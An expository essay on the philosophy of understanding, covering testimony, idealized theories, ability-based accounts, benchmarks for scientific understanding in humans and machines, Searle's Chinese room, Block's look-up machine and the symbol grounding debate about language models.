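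Her best examples come from mathematics, such as the student who believes every line of a derivation but doesn't see why it works. Grimm says a person can assent to any number of such claims without grasping anything. This is awkward for Grimm if understanding is knowledge, because we expect testimony to provide knowledge. He can reply that testimony provides only one kind. Trusting someone else's sum gives us a different kind of knowledge from working it out ourselves.

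Boyd argues that being told something is sometimes enough to understand it. If a friend says that he left home early because of roadworks, we understand why he left early as soon as we understand the sentence. Someone who has never played the video game *Pong* can understand how to play it once she is told to move the paddle to hit the square. She still has to grasp how the parts of the instruction fit together, but she does so as she takes it in.

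What counts as easy depends on the listener. An experienced boxer who has fought only right-handers may understand how to fight a left-hander after hearing one sentence about which hand to counter, while a beginner would need weeks of practice. Similarly, an electrician who heard "faulty wiring" from the fire chief would probably have understood at once why the house burned down.

The electrician already had nearly all the understanding, and the chief supplied only a missing fact, as a defender of Zagzebski could point out. But learning a fact from someone also depends on what the listener already knows. The boy could not have learned even that the wiring was faulty if he had never heard of wires. Boyd is therefore right that people can sometimes gain understanding by being told, though he accepts that this may not work for anything difficult. Hannon lists Sliwa as another philosopher who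 thinks that testimony can pass on understanding. Sliwa has good reason to think so, since on her view anyone who learns why something is so by being told thereby understands why.

Testimony separates understanding from knowledge less sharply than Zagzebski suggests, but it helps explain why teachers distrust a student who can only repeat what they said. The student may know that a derivation is correct without understanding it, because his teacher told him so, just as he knows her name because she told him.

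### Understanding through false theories

Most philosophers accept that understanding why something happened requires truth. Someone who wrongly blames an arsonist for a house fire doesn't understand why the house burned down, however coherent the story is. Zagzebski has argued that understanding, unlike knowledge, is transparent to the person who has it, so nobody can understand something without understanding that she does. Grimm replies with the example of a person who finds a refrigerator warm, sees that it is unplugged, and thinks she understands why it stopped. In fact a short circuit broke it, and somebody unplugged it afterward for fear of fire, so she has the experience of understanding but is wrong about the cause.

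Whole subjects are harder, because scientists often explain them with theories that are not strictly true. The ideal gas is Catherine Elgin's best-known example. Its molecules take up no space and exert no forces on one another. Suppose that one of them, with mass m and speed v, bounces straight back and forth between two walls a distance L apart. It hits a given wall every 2L/v seconds, and its momentum changes by 2mv each time, so the average force on the wall is mv²/L. Dividing by the wall's area gives the pressure:

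pressure from one molecule = mv² / V

where V is the volume of the container. If we halve the volume without changing the temperature, the speed stays the same and the pressure doubles. Real gases do very nearly this under ordinary conditions. But no real gas is ideal, since its molecules have a size, attract one another and collide constantly. Elgin concludes that a theory can be false and still help us understand the world, and that anyone who insists on truth can't make sense of what science has achieved.

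According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology*, Pritchard replies that physicists can use the ideal gas law without believing it is strictly true. They treat it as a useful fiction, and a physicist who thought ideal gases really existed would understand gases less well than her colleagues. Elgin grants that physicists need not believe the law, but this still leaves unexplained how a fiction can help anyone understand a fact.

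Michael Strevens has an answer that Grimm finds congenial. He thinks a good idealization is false only about things that make no difference to what it explains, so its true parts provide the whole explanation. When the volume of a gas halves, its pressure doubles because the molecules hit the walls twice as often, and the simple model is right about that. Real molecules also collide with each other, but those collisions are not part of the reason the pressure doubles. By leaving them out, the physicist shows that they don't matter here. At very high pressures the size of the molecules does matter, and the simple model stops giving the right answers.

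In Elgin's other examples, people believe the falsehood. Copernicus thought that the Earth moves around the sun in a circle, but Kepler showed that the path is an ellipse. We would still say that Copernicus understood the planets better than astronomers who put the Earth at the center. Strevens's kind of answer works fairly well here. Copernicus could explain that Mars sometimes seems to move backward across the sky because the Earth is overtaking it. That explanation doesn't depend on whether the orbits are perfect circles.

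Elgin describes a second grader who thinks that humans descended from apes. Strictly speaking, Elgin says, humans and the other great apes descended from a common ancestor that was not an ape. This mistake is central to what the child believes about human evolution, and without it she is left with little more than the idea that humans came from some earlier animal. That idea is still much better than thinking that humans did not evolve. A philosopher who holds that understanding requires true beliefs can say that this idea is all the child understands, while Elgin would say that the child's false belief is itself a first step in understanding evolution.

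Zagzebski goes further and suggests that the truth can hinder understanding. For most purposes, she argues, we understand falling objects better by believing that they accelerate at 32 feet per second every second than by trying to take in the far more complicated truth, which includes the pull of objects other than the Earth. But truth must matter to some extent, because otherwise two people could understand a subject equally well even though each denied everything the other believed about it. Students also say things like "I thought I understood this until I saw my grade", which would make little sense if a coherent set of beliefs were enough for understanding.

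### A learner who has only read

Suppose that everything a learner grasps about electrical fires comes from books. The learner may be a person who has never touched a wire or a language model trained on text. Kvanvig does not object to learning this way, since his own example of someone who understands is a reader. For him, the source of the learner's beliefs doesn't matter if they are true and the learner sees how they explain one another. To credit a model with understanding, he would still need to find that it has beliefs and sees connections among them.

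Zagzebski would ask whether the author or the reader did the work, since a reader who is given every step from loose wire to flame may only remember the steps. She also describes understanding as a state of "conscious transparency", so on her view a model that is not conscious doesn't understand anything, however good its explanations are. The refrigerator case shows only that people can seem to understand when they don't, which doesn't refute her view. But other philosophers, including Alison Hills, deny that understanding is transparent, and someone who agrees with them has less reason to think it requires consciousness.

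Grimm and Khalifa would want to know more about the books. Much of the text that language models learn from is inaccurate, like the shelf from which Kvanvig's reader took her history. But a model learns from a large share of that text, rather than from one book picked at random. It may end up with the right explanation because the more accurate texts agree with one another and with the rest of what it has learned, or only because that explanation was the most common. In the second case, a few more copies of the inaccurate texts would have changed its answer, and by Khalifa's standard it would not have grasped the explanation.

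Elgin would not mind that many of the books simplify, but would care more about whether the learner can tell a simplification from a plain statement of fact, for example by saying when the ideal gas law stops being accurate. For Sliwa, understanding why faulty wiring causes fires is the same as knowing why. On this view, if knowledge requires belief, whether a model understands why depends partly on whether it has beliefs.

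Pritchard's boy could learn from the same books that a loose connection resists the current, that the resistance produces heat, and that enough heat will set fire to the wood around it. Grimm would then ask him whether the house would have burned if the power had been off, or if the wire had run through brick.

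## Whether understanding is a kind of ability

The boy would have to work something out to answer Grimm's questions about the power and the brick, but not to repeat what the fire chief told him. Philosophers who hold an ability-based account think understanding consists in being able to work out such answers. Others agree that people who understand can do this, but think the ability comes from what those people know.

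### "Now I can go on"

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein describes a pupil learning to write the numbers 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. If the pupil writes 1, 0, 3, 2, 5, 4, we are tempted to say that he has misunderstood the teacher, whereas random mistakes would suggest that he hasn't understood anything. He might eventually get to 100 without an error, but Wittgenstein thought nobody could say how many correct numbers it takes to show that he has understood the system.

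In another example, one person writes 1, 5, 11, 19, 29 while a second person looks for the rule. Suddenly the second person says "Now I can go on!" He may have tried various formulas and found that n² + n − 1 gives the nth number. Perhaps he noticed that the differences are 4, 6, 8 and 10, without thinking of a formula. Or he may recognize the series, or feel that it is easy and continue it.

Someone who says "Now I can go on" isn't reporting a particular experience, since any of several might have led him to say it. He might think of a formula without knowing how to use it, or feel at ease just before making a mistake. Wittgenstein compared this to suddenly remembering a tune. Someone who says "Now I know it" can't mean that the whole tune has just run through his head, and he may still get stuck when he starts to sing. Wittgenstein suggested treating such words as a signal rather than a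 description of a mental state. Other people judge whether the speaker used the signal correctly by what he does next.

They also take the circumstances into account. If someone has learned algebra and used similar formulas before, thinking of the formula gives him good reason to say that he can go on. If he then fails, we won't always conclude he was wrong. He may have been able to go on, but somebody interrupted him and he lost his train of thought.

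Wittgenstein wrote that "understand" is closely related to "can" and advised his readers not to think of understanding as a mental process, but he didn't define it as an ability. Ryle came closer when he wrote that understanding is a part of knowing how. He meant that a spectator who follows a chess game uses some of the same know-how as the players. She needn't play as well as they do, but someone who knows nothing about chess sees only pieces moving. Ryle was writing about understanding what people do and say, and his claim is harder to apply to understanding a fact, such as that ice floats, because there is no performance to follow.

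### Six abilities

Alison Hills has a more detailed proposal, which does apply to facts of this kind. Ice floats because it is less dense than liquid water. In ice, the water molecules hold one another in an open framework, so a given weight of ice takes up about 9% more room than the same weight of water. According to Hills, someone who understands why ice floats has six abilities:

1. She can follow someone else's explanation. When she reads about the open framework, she sees what it has to do with floating.
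2. She can explain it in her own words, perhaps by saying that a lump of ice weighs less than the same amount of water.
3. She can draw the conclusion from the reason. If she had never seen ice in a drink, she could work out that it floats from the information that it is less dense than water.
4. She can do the same in a similar case. Told that solid candle wax is denser than melted wax, she concludes that a lump of it will sink in melted wax.
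5. She can find the reason for the fact. Told that ice floats, she explains this by its density rather than its coldness or hardness.
6. She can find the reason for a similar fact. Told that an egg sinks in tap water but floats in very salty water, she says that the salt has made the water denser than the egg.

Hills thinks that a person who grasps how a reason is related to a fact has that relationship under her control. A reader could learn from a book that Tibbles is a cat, that she is a mammal, and that she is a mammal because she is a cat. Hills argues that the reader might know all this and still be unable to draw the connection herself.

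The list is demanding. Pritchard and Grimm also expect people who understand to be able to explain things and answer questions, but neither explicitly requires all six abilities. Each ability comes in degrees, since explanations can be more or less detailed and new cases more or less similar to the old one.

### If things had been different

James Woodward proposed a related test for explanations, which is whether they let us answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. In an old example from the philosopher Henry Kyburg, a magician casts a spell on some table salt and puts it in water. All salt under the spell dissolves in water, so we can correctly deduce that this salt will dissolve. But the spell doesn't explain why the salt dissolves, because it would have dissolved without the spell.

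The explanation of floating ice does much better. A floating object pushes aside its own weight of water, so:

density of ice × whole volume = density of water × volume below the surface

Ice has about 0.92 times the density of water, so about 92% of a floating ice cube is below the surface. A cube twice the size would float with the same share of its volume under water. In pure alcohol, which is less dense than ice, the cube would sink. On the Moon, an ice cube in a glass of water in a heated room would float exactly as deep as on Earth, because weaker gravity reduces the weight of the ice and the weight of the water in the same proportion. A student might correctly predict that the cube would sink in alcohol but be surprised by how it floats on the Moon. She understands why ice floats, but less well than someone who can predict both.

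Philosophers who disagree about whether understanding is an ability can still use Woodward's test. Grimm, who thinks understanding is knowledge, wrote in 2014 that people who grasp how things depend on one another will characteristically be able to answer the test's what-if questions. In his view, a person's answers show that she has the knowledge. On an ability-based account, being able to give those answers is at least part of her understanding.

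### Changing a representation and using a theory

Daniel Wilkenfeld's 2013 account combines an ability with a mental representation. On his view, a person understands something if she has a mental representation of it that she could change in small ways to draw useful conclusions about a slightly different situation, or to act in it. What counts as useful depends on the context. For example, someone with a mental map of her neighborhood who hears that a bridge has closed can remove it from the map and find another way home. A man who had memorized a list of turns might get home just as quickly on an ordinary day, but he couldn't adjust his list when the bridge closed. In later work, Wilkenfeld stressed that someone who understands needs to store only a small core of information from which she can piece together the rest. A student might forget the quadratic formula, for instance, but rebuild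 it by completing the square.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the possibility that people sometimes grasp how things work before they have a mental representation of them. Someone handling a machine might notice how its parts are connected and only later form a mental map of it. Wilkenfeld could reply that a person who can tell what would happen if they moved another part must already represent the machine in some way.

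Henk de Regt's account is about scientists and emphasizes skill in using a theory. *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines* (Barman, Caron and colleagues, 2024) quotes two criteria from his 2017 book. One is that scientists understand a phenomenon if and only if there is an explanation of it that is based on an intelligible theory, fits the evidence and is internally consistent. The other is a sufficient condition for intelligibility. A theory is intelligible to scientists in a particular context if they "can recognize qualitatively characteristic consequences" of it without doing exact calculations.

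Suppose, for example, that we heat the air in a sealed steel container. A physicist who can use the molecular theory will see at once that the pressure must rise, because faster molecules hit the walls harder and more often. A student might calculate the right pressure from a formula without having expected it to rise. The difference also matters in research. Mitchell and Krakauer mention a long-standing criticism that quantum mechanics lets physicists calculate effectively but doesn't give them conceptual understanding.

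Because intelligibility depends partly on scientists' skills, a theory can be intelligible to one generation and not to another. De Regt argues that this counts against treating understanding as a kind of knowledge, since he doubts that standards for knowledge could vary so much with time and discipline. He also argues, like Elgin, that scientists gain understanding from false theories, and Strevens's answer applies here too.

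### Comprehension built from competences

Daniel Dennett applied the idea of understanding as ability far beyond science. In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), he argued that competence usually comes before comprehension, contrary to the common assumption that comprehension makes competence possible. Schools follow that assumption when they try to get pupils to understand a subject so that they can do things with it. Alan Turing had shown in the 1930s that a machine could do arithmetic without knowing what arithmetic is, by carrying out steps that are each too simple to require understanding. Natural selection has likewise produced birds that lead foxes away from their nests by pretending to have a broken wing, and the birds don't need to know why this works.

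Dennett concluded that comprehension is made up of competences and comes in degrees. He denied that it is an extra ingredient or the source of competence. But he did not say that every competence is a case of comprehension. An automatic elevator is competent to send the nearest car but comprehends almost nothing. A bird that watches a fox and limps more dramatically when the fox looks away comprehends a little more than one that always limps the same way. People comprehend far more, partly because they can put their reasons into words and ask whether those reasons are good.

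An opponent may think that no set of competences could amount to understanding. Dennett's approach suggests asking what is missing. If the missing thing would affect what someone can do, Dennett can add it to the list of competences. Otherwise, it is hard to see how a teacher could ever have had grounds for thinking that a student had it. The opponent might answer that the missing thing is conscious experience, which each of us knows about from our own case. That answer would clarify the disagreement, but the opponent would still need to argue that understanding has to be conscious.

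### Tricks

Suppose a student memorizes that wood, wax and ice float in water while metal and stone sink. He does well on a quiz about which objects float without knowing why ice does. Computer scientists call the equivalent in machines shortcut learning. BERT's reliance on words such as "not" in the test of arguments is an example.

Defenders of ability-based accounts reply that the quiz tested the wrong ability. The student will answer incorrectly if we ask about pumice, a stone that floats in water, or about a steel bolt placed in mercury, where it floats. He also lacks most of Hills's abilities, since he can't explain his answers or work out whether solid wax floats in melted wax.

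This answer works against any trick that fails somewhere, but it works less well against an imagined look-up table with an answer to every question that anyone will ask. A philosopher who says that the table doesn't understand because of *how* it produces its answers has accepted part of a model-based account. Wilkenfeld can consistently say this, since he requires a representation that can be changed, but someone who thinks that only performance matters can't.

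### Understanding without showing it

A physicist who becomes completely paralyzed still understands physics, although she can no longer answer questions. Hills can easily reply that drawing a conclusion doesn't require moving, so the physicist can still work out what would happen if a gas got hotter. She even keeps the ability to explain, in the sense that the pianist who lost her arms still knows how to play.

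Galen Strawson imagined a harder case, in which creatures rooted to the ground spend their lives watching the weather. They have beliefs and hopes about it but no disposition to behave in any way, and they never had an ability to act that an injury could hide. If such creatures are possible, they might understand why dark clouds bring rain. An ability-based account can allow this if it counts thinking something through as an ability, but then other people can't always observe abilities.

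Another problem is that Hills requires the ability to explain, but some people can't put their understanding into words. Peter Lipton said he had never properly understood why planets sometimes seem to move backward until he saw it demonstrated in a planetarium. He thought someone could gain understanding this way without being able to state an explanation. We could drop the requirement to explain in words and let people show what they understand by drawing or moving a model. That seems right for planets, since a viewer who can say what a slower planet would appear to do has clearly understood something.

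Sliwa (2017), in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, makes a related objection to Hills's account of moral understanding. Hills takes moral understanding to consist of abilities to give and follow moral explanations and to draw moral conclusions. Sliwa considers this too narrow and proposes that moral understanding is the ability to know right from wrong. A woman who always notices when teasing has become cruel, but can't explain how she can tell, could have a good deal of this ability. Since this is an ability to know, someone can call understanding an ability and still give knowledge the central place.

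### Sullivan's objection

In 2018, Emily Sullivan accepted Hills's list but denied that it makes understanding a kind of know-how. She compared three sorts of ability. The first, which includes seeing and comprehending speech, involves no deliberate judgment. The second does involve judgment, as when a detective decides which witnesses to trust. The third is embodied, like a potter's ability to center clay on a wheel, and watching videos doesn't guarantee that someone will acquire it.

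Ordinary knowledge depends on perception, comprehension and judgment. A detective may know what happened because he judged a witness correctly, but what he knows is still a fact. Sullivan argues that the six abilities Hills describes are of these kinds, unlike a potter's skill. Following an explanation takes comprehension, and drawing a conclusion takes judgment. Someone can understand why potters center the clay before raising the walls of a vase without being able to do either. If Sullivan is right, a philosopher who thinks understanding is propositional knowledge can accept all six abilities without first defending intellectualism about know-how.

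New cases are the hardest part of Hills's list for Sullivan. She points out that a person knows something only if they would also have been right in slightly different conditions. She infers that someone who can reliably conclude that ice floats can draw similar conclusions about similar things without any further ability.

But a child might learn from a reliable book that ice floats because it is less dense than water. If ice had been denser, she would have read that instead and been right again. She may still have no idea whether solid wax floats in melted wax, since she relies on the book rather than her own reasoning. Sullivan could answer that the child never drew the conclusion herself and so lacks the relevant judgment even for ice. But then the child knows why ice floats and lacks an ability that understanding requires, which is what Hills claimed.

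Part of the disagreement is about the word "know-how". Sullivan connects it with handling objects, whereas Ryle also applied it to arguing and telling jokes. Ryle would have said that Lewis Carroll's pupil, who couldn't see that a conclusion followed, lacked know-how. Some writers use separate terms instead. Stuart, in *Pragmatic Understanding and AI*, lists pragmatic understanding, which is roughly being able to do something, alongside objectual understanding. Sullivan's comparison with the potter shows that the abilities involved in understanding why are intellectual, but not that everyone who knows an explanation has them.

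### One test for people and machines

Barman, de Regt and colleagues want to test scientific understanding in people and machines by one standard. They argue that understanding is an ability to perform certain tasks, and that nobody has shown why it should require the mechanisms of a human brain. They also point out that we usually judge other people's understanding through exams and exercises, rather than by inspecting mechanisms. That is a good reason to treat answers as evidence of understanding, but it doesn't show that understanding is the ability to give them. They sometimes make the more cautious claim that understanding "is, or at least involves, an ability", which is enough to justify a test.

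In their framework, the degree to which someone understands a phenomenon depends on how far she has a sufficiently complete representation of it, can generate consistent and accurate explanations of it, and can correctly infer how it would change in a broad range of circumstances. Each of these has its own type of question. Their example of a weight bouncing on a spring is useful here. The time it takes to go up and down once is

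T = 2π√(m/k)

where m is the mass of the weight and k is the stiffness of the spring.

- *What-questions* ask for facts, such as the stiffness of this spring. A student or a machine may retrieve the answer from memory, a database or the internet.
- *Why-questions* ask for explanations, such as why a heavier weight bounces more slowly. They can also ask for a contrast (why one patient rather than another got better) or a shared feature (why hedgehogs and bears both hibernate). An unusual contrast makes it less likely that a memorized answer will do.
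- *W-questions* are Woodward's questions about what would happen if things were different. If the spring were four times as stiff, the weight would take half as long to go up and down. If the spring broke, the formula would no longer apply, so the student has to know the limits of her explanation as well.

Philosophers who define understanding by abilities also require a representation, which may seem odd. In practice, anyone who can retrieve the right facts meets this requirement, including a student with an open textbook.

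Experts in each field would write the questions, weight some more heavily than others, and keep the answers off the internet. The result would be a score, because Barman and colleagues think understanding comes in degrees. They admit it would be hard to agree on how high a score is enough. They also suggest including questions that scientists can't yet answer. If a machine's answers later turned out to be right, it might have had an understanding that no human had at the time.

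A reviewer asked why they don't use w-questions alone. They replied that such a test would give no credit to someone who could explain a phenomenon but not reason about changes to it. They added that anyone who can answer w-questions should also be able to answer why-questions. Lipton's planetarium is a reason to doubt this, because a viewer may be able to predict how a slower planet would appear to move and still be unable to explain why.

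The benchmark was partly a response to *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (Krenn, Pollice and colleagues, 2022), which proposed that a machine understands a theory if it can teach the theory to a human student so well that a referee can't distinguish the quality of the machine's explanations from the student's. Barman and colleagues object that a teacher who understands perfectly would fail with a poor student, and that a teacher and student who were equally wrong could pass. They would instead test the student before and after the lesson, with different questions on the same material, and test the teacher separately.

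The 2024 paper is a proposal without test results. Some of the same people developed it further with physicists in *Towards a Large Physics Benchmark* (Barman, Caron and colleagues, 2025), which bases its question types "loosely" on the earlier ones. The benchmark uses multiple-choice questions, derivations with a single correct result, and programming problems, such as writing code to pick out rare particle collisions that produce four top quarks. Experts rate the difficulty of the multiple-choice questions and derivations from 1 to 5, and a higher rating is supposed to mean that a correct answer takes more understanding.

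Derivations and programming problems are easier to score than explanations, but they measure something different. A derivation can be difficult because the algebra is long. Barman and colleagues reply that nobody can consistently get hard derivations right without going through the key steps. That is plausible for derivations but less clear for the programming problems, since a program can pick out the right collisions by finding statistical patterns, and writing it may require more knowledge of machine learning than of top quarks.

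*The Illusion of What If* (2026) describes a test closer to the w-questions. Of its 220 what-if questions, 113 are about science and technology, 79 are about the humanities and social sciences, and 28 combine the two. Many such questions have no single correct answer, so each comes with its own marking guide instead of a model conclusion.

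## Whether right answers are enough for understanding

A teacher with a marking guide gives the same credit for the same answer, whoever or whatever wrote it. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block each imagined a machine whose answers would earn full marks. Searle's machine follows rules for arranging symbols, and he argued that it would not understand them. Block's looks up every reply in a list, and he argued that it would not be intelligent.

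### The Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) responded to claims about a program that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written to answer questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate the hamburger, but readers assume that he didn't. Schank's program could answer questions like this because it contained a "script", a store of general information about restaurants. Searle used "strong AI" to mean the view that a computer running the right program literally understands the stories. He did not object to "weak AI", which treats computers as useful tools for studying the mind.

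He tested strong AI by imagining that he did the computer's work himself:

1. Searle, who knows no Chinese, sits in a locked room with a batch of Chinese writing.
2. He receives a second batch, along with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first. He can tell the symbols apart only by their shapes.
3. He receives a third batch, with more rules that specify which symbols to hand back.
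4. The people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. They call the rules a program and the symbols he hands back answers, but he knows none of this.
5. In time, he follows the rules so well, and the programmers write them so well, that nobody could distinguish his answers from those of a native speaker.

Searle thought it obvious that he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese. If the people outside also gave him stories in English, he would answer questions about those equally well, but he would know what the words meant. In the Chinese case, he does everything a computer running the program does. He concluded that running the program doesn't make a computer understand Chinese either.

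The argument doesn't depend on the details of Schank's program, because Searle could also follow a better program's rules without understanding Chinese. He summed this up by saying that programs have syntax (rules for handling symbols by their shapes) but no semantics (what the symbols are about).

Searle accepted that understanding comes in degrees. He understood stories well in English, less well in French, even less in German and not at all in Chinese, and he thought the computer likewise understood nothing. He denied only that running a program is enough for understanding. He thought some machines can think, since he considered the brain a machine. In his view, brains produce understanding through their biology, and it is an open question whether some other chemistry could do the same.

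Some critics asked how Searle knew that other people understand Chinese, if not from what they say and do. He answered that he was asking what understanding is, not how we detect it. He could therefore accept a person's answers as good evidence of understanding while denying that they constitute it.

### The systems reply

Many AI researchers answered Searle with the systems reply, which holds that the whole system understands Chinese even though the man in the room doesn't. The man is only one part of that system, which also includes the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols.

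The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes a similar case from a 1961 Soviet short story. In a stadium, 1,400 mathematics students spend four hours doing small calculations and passing the results to their neighbors. The next day they learn that together they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. None of the students understood the sentence, and the protagonist concludes that even a perfect simulation of thinking is not thinking. A defender of the systems reply can point out that no single neuron in a translator's brain understands Portuguese either.

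Searle answered that the man could memorize the rules and the symbols, do all the calculations in his head, and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him. He still wouldn't understand Chinese, so Searle thought the system couldn't either.

Searle's critics could say that the man's head now contains two subsystems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese. Searle replied that the two are nothing alike, because the English subsystem knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, whereas the Chinese one knows only that one squiggle follows another. He added that the only reason to credit the Chinese subsystem with understanding is that it gives the right answers, and the dispute was about whether right answers are enough. He also worried that the same reasoning would credit a stomach with understanding, because we can describe it as processing information too.

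Searle is right that his critics can't simply assume that the answers prove understanding. But his own inference from the man to the system is also open to doubt. A laptop can run a program that imitates an old game console. The imitated console consists entirely of what the laptop is doing, yet it can run out of memory when the laptop has plenty left. What is true of the laptop can therefore be false of a system running on it. Similarly, the man's ignorance of Chinese doesn't rule out that a system he is running understands Chinese, though it gives us no reason to think that one does.

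Searle and Daniel Dennett repeated the disagreement in The New York Review of Books. Searle had written to Dennett that bits of paper add nothing to the powers of the man's brain. Dennett replied that Searle had misunderstood the systems reply, because nobody had claimed that the paper did.

What the rulebook contains also matters. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) points out that someone outside the room could ask in Chinese for any sum, such as 7,823 + 4,567. There are infinitely many sums, so a finite rulebook can't list all the answers and has to include a method of adding. The man would follow this method without knowing that he was adding. The paper also objects that defenders of the systems reply don't say where in the system the understanding is or how to measure it, but its point about sums still shows that the room isn't just a list of replies.

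### A machine that looks everything up

Block's machine is just a list of replies. It comes from *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), which argues against the view that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to any series of remarks. This view developed from Alan Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Block used "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason, rather than being cleverer than other people.

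Block started from the fact that a typist can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour. Suppose a large team picks out every conversation in which the second speaker's replies make sense. To keep the replies consistent, the team might choose the ones that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. The team then records these conversations on tape.

When someone types a sentence A, the machine finds the conversations on its tape that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. If the person then types C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of those. It will reply sensibly for an hour whatever anyone says to it, but Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, a programmer thought of it and put it on the tape.

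Block compared the machine to a man called Jones who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves into his game with the other. His play looks brilliant, but once we learn how he does it, we stop treating the moves as evidence of his own skill.

But Block said that if engineers gave a machine ways of learning and solving problems, the intelligence it showed would be its own, not theirs. He also didn't think a machine has to work as we do to be intelligent. If Martians talked, traded and made good movies, he thought it would be chauvinist to call them unintelligent just because their minds worked differently. He claimed only that some ways of producing sensible replies, such as looking them all up, don't involve intelligence. He admitted that he couldn't say exactly what such a machine lacks.

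Hanoch Ben-Yami objects in *Behaviorism and psychologism* that the machine's linguistic behavior, rather than its inner workings, shows it isn't intelligent. For example, a machine with old tapes can't discuss this morning's news. Block had a reply to that example: the programmers could imitate a castaway who has heard no news for 25 years. The castaway would be intelligent, so ignorance of recent events doesn't show that the machine isn't.

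### How big the list would have to be

Block's critics also said that his machine was impossible. He himself roughly estimated that there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible hour-long conversations, assuming 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words and 100 such sentences in an hour. But he replied that his argument requires only that the machine be logically possible. This is a fair reply to someone who *defines* intelligence as a capacity to respond sensibly, because a definition has to hold in imaginary cases too.

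For real language models, the size of the list is decisive. Suppose that a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and we consider only exchanges 100 tokens long, which is about 75 words of English. There are 50,000 possibilities for each token, so the number of exchanges is

50,000¹⁰⁰ = 5¹⁰⁰ × 10⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁷⁰

Most of the exchanges would be gibberish, but even if only ten tokens made sense at each point, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ sensible ones. Physicists estimate that the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms, and a model with a trillion weights has only 10¹² numbers to store anything in. No real model can be a table of this kind, so most of its replies must come from procedures that each cover many cases.

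Those procedures might still be crude. Beckmann and Queloz describe the skeptical view that a language model mostly uses statistics about short sequences of words, such as how often "The best pet is a" precedes "dog" rather than "cat". A trillion weights could store a great many of these statistics, so the calculation that rules out Block's table doesn't rule out a very large collection of crude procedures.

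### LOOK-UP, EQUATION and four considerations

Chen and colleagues compare what different accounts of understanding imply about two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls. On their test, LOOK-UP, which uses a table of measurements, scored 83%, and EQUATION, which uses the formula d = ½gt², scored 76%. The researchers discuss four things we might consider when asking which program understands falling objects.

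One is whether the program has a suitable *internal model*. Without air resistance, an object falls 4.9 meters in one second, 19.6 meters in two and 44.1 meters in three. LOOK-UP could store all three figures, but nothing in it connects them. EQUATION represents the relation between distance and time, which implies that doubling the time quadruples the distance. On a model-based account, EQUATION understands falling objects better, even if both programs score the same. But the program must also be able to apply its model. We would hesitate to say that someone understood Newton's law of gravitation if she regularly misapplied it, even if a brain scan showed that her brain encoded it.

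EQUATION and LOOK-UP also differ in *ability*. EQUATION can handle times that are missing from the table, and it could be adapted to the Moon by changing one number. Gravity there is about a sixth as strong, so an object falls about 3.2 meters in two seconds. LOOK-UP would need a new set of measurements. Yet EQUATION would be badly wrong about a feather falling through air. We have to decide whether its ability concerns falling objects in general or only those that air hardly slows, and we can't settle this with any finite set of questions. Chen and colleagues note that this is one reason researchers look inside a system even if they care mainly about what it can do.

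*Causal history* can favor LOOK-UP. If its entries are real measurements, real objects falling through air produced them. EQUATION may have a similar history, but the example doesn't specify one. History seems to matter most when we ask *what* a system understands. An image-recognition program's "class 949" is about strawberries because the people who labeled its training pictures used that class for strawberries. Or suppose an AI therapist has learned about a patient called Alex, and talking to a different Alex would have left it in exactly the same state. If we say it understands only the Alex it has talked to, we are relying on its history.

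Finally, understanding might require *experience*. This wouldn't distinguish LOOK-UP from EQUATION, since presumably neither feels anything, but it seems more relevant to understanding people. A mother who tells her 13-year-old daughter that she doesn't know what love is means that the girl hasn't felt it, even if she can define the word. Chen and colleagues suggest that experience may be needed only as a cause. Perhaps nobody can build an accurate internal model of love without having been in love, but the understanding would be the model, not the feeling that led to it. Searle later restated his argument as one about consciousness, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the 1980 version doesn't directly support this change.

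Chen and colleagues treat models and abilities as the two core accounts, and history and experience as requirements that a philosopher might add to either. They don't choose among them because they think the best choice depends on our purposes. Someone who only wants to know how far a particular ball will fall in two seconds has good reason to use LOOK-UP. For most questions about whether a student or a language model understands a school subject, models and abilities seem more important than history and experience. A student who learned physics from a book and felt nothing in particular while learning it may still understand it well.

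### Words and the world

Many critics of language models do think history is essential, because models learn about the world from text. The psychologist Stevan Harnad compared understanding words only through other words to learning Chinese as a first language from a Chinese dictionary written in Chinese. The learner would go from one string of symbols to another and never reach what the symbols stand for. Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) discusses it alongside a more recent argument about an octopus.

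Emily Bender and Alexander Koller describe a thought experiment in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). Two English speakers live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which messages tend to follow which, though it has never seen the islands. One day it cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the speakers. Its replies are convincing in small talk, but then the other speaker writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to use some sticks in self-defense. The octopus can't help, because it has no idea what a bear or a stick is. Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between words and what a speaker intends to communicate by them. They argue that nobody can learn this relation from the words alone.

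The bear example is the weakest part of this argument today. Language models can give reasonable advice about bears, since they have learned from far more text than two islanders could send each other. Bender and Koller can reply that a system may give good advice without knowing what the advice is about. But then they can no longer cite a failure to help as evidence that the system doesn't understand, and their argument depends on their definition of meaning.

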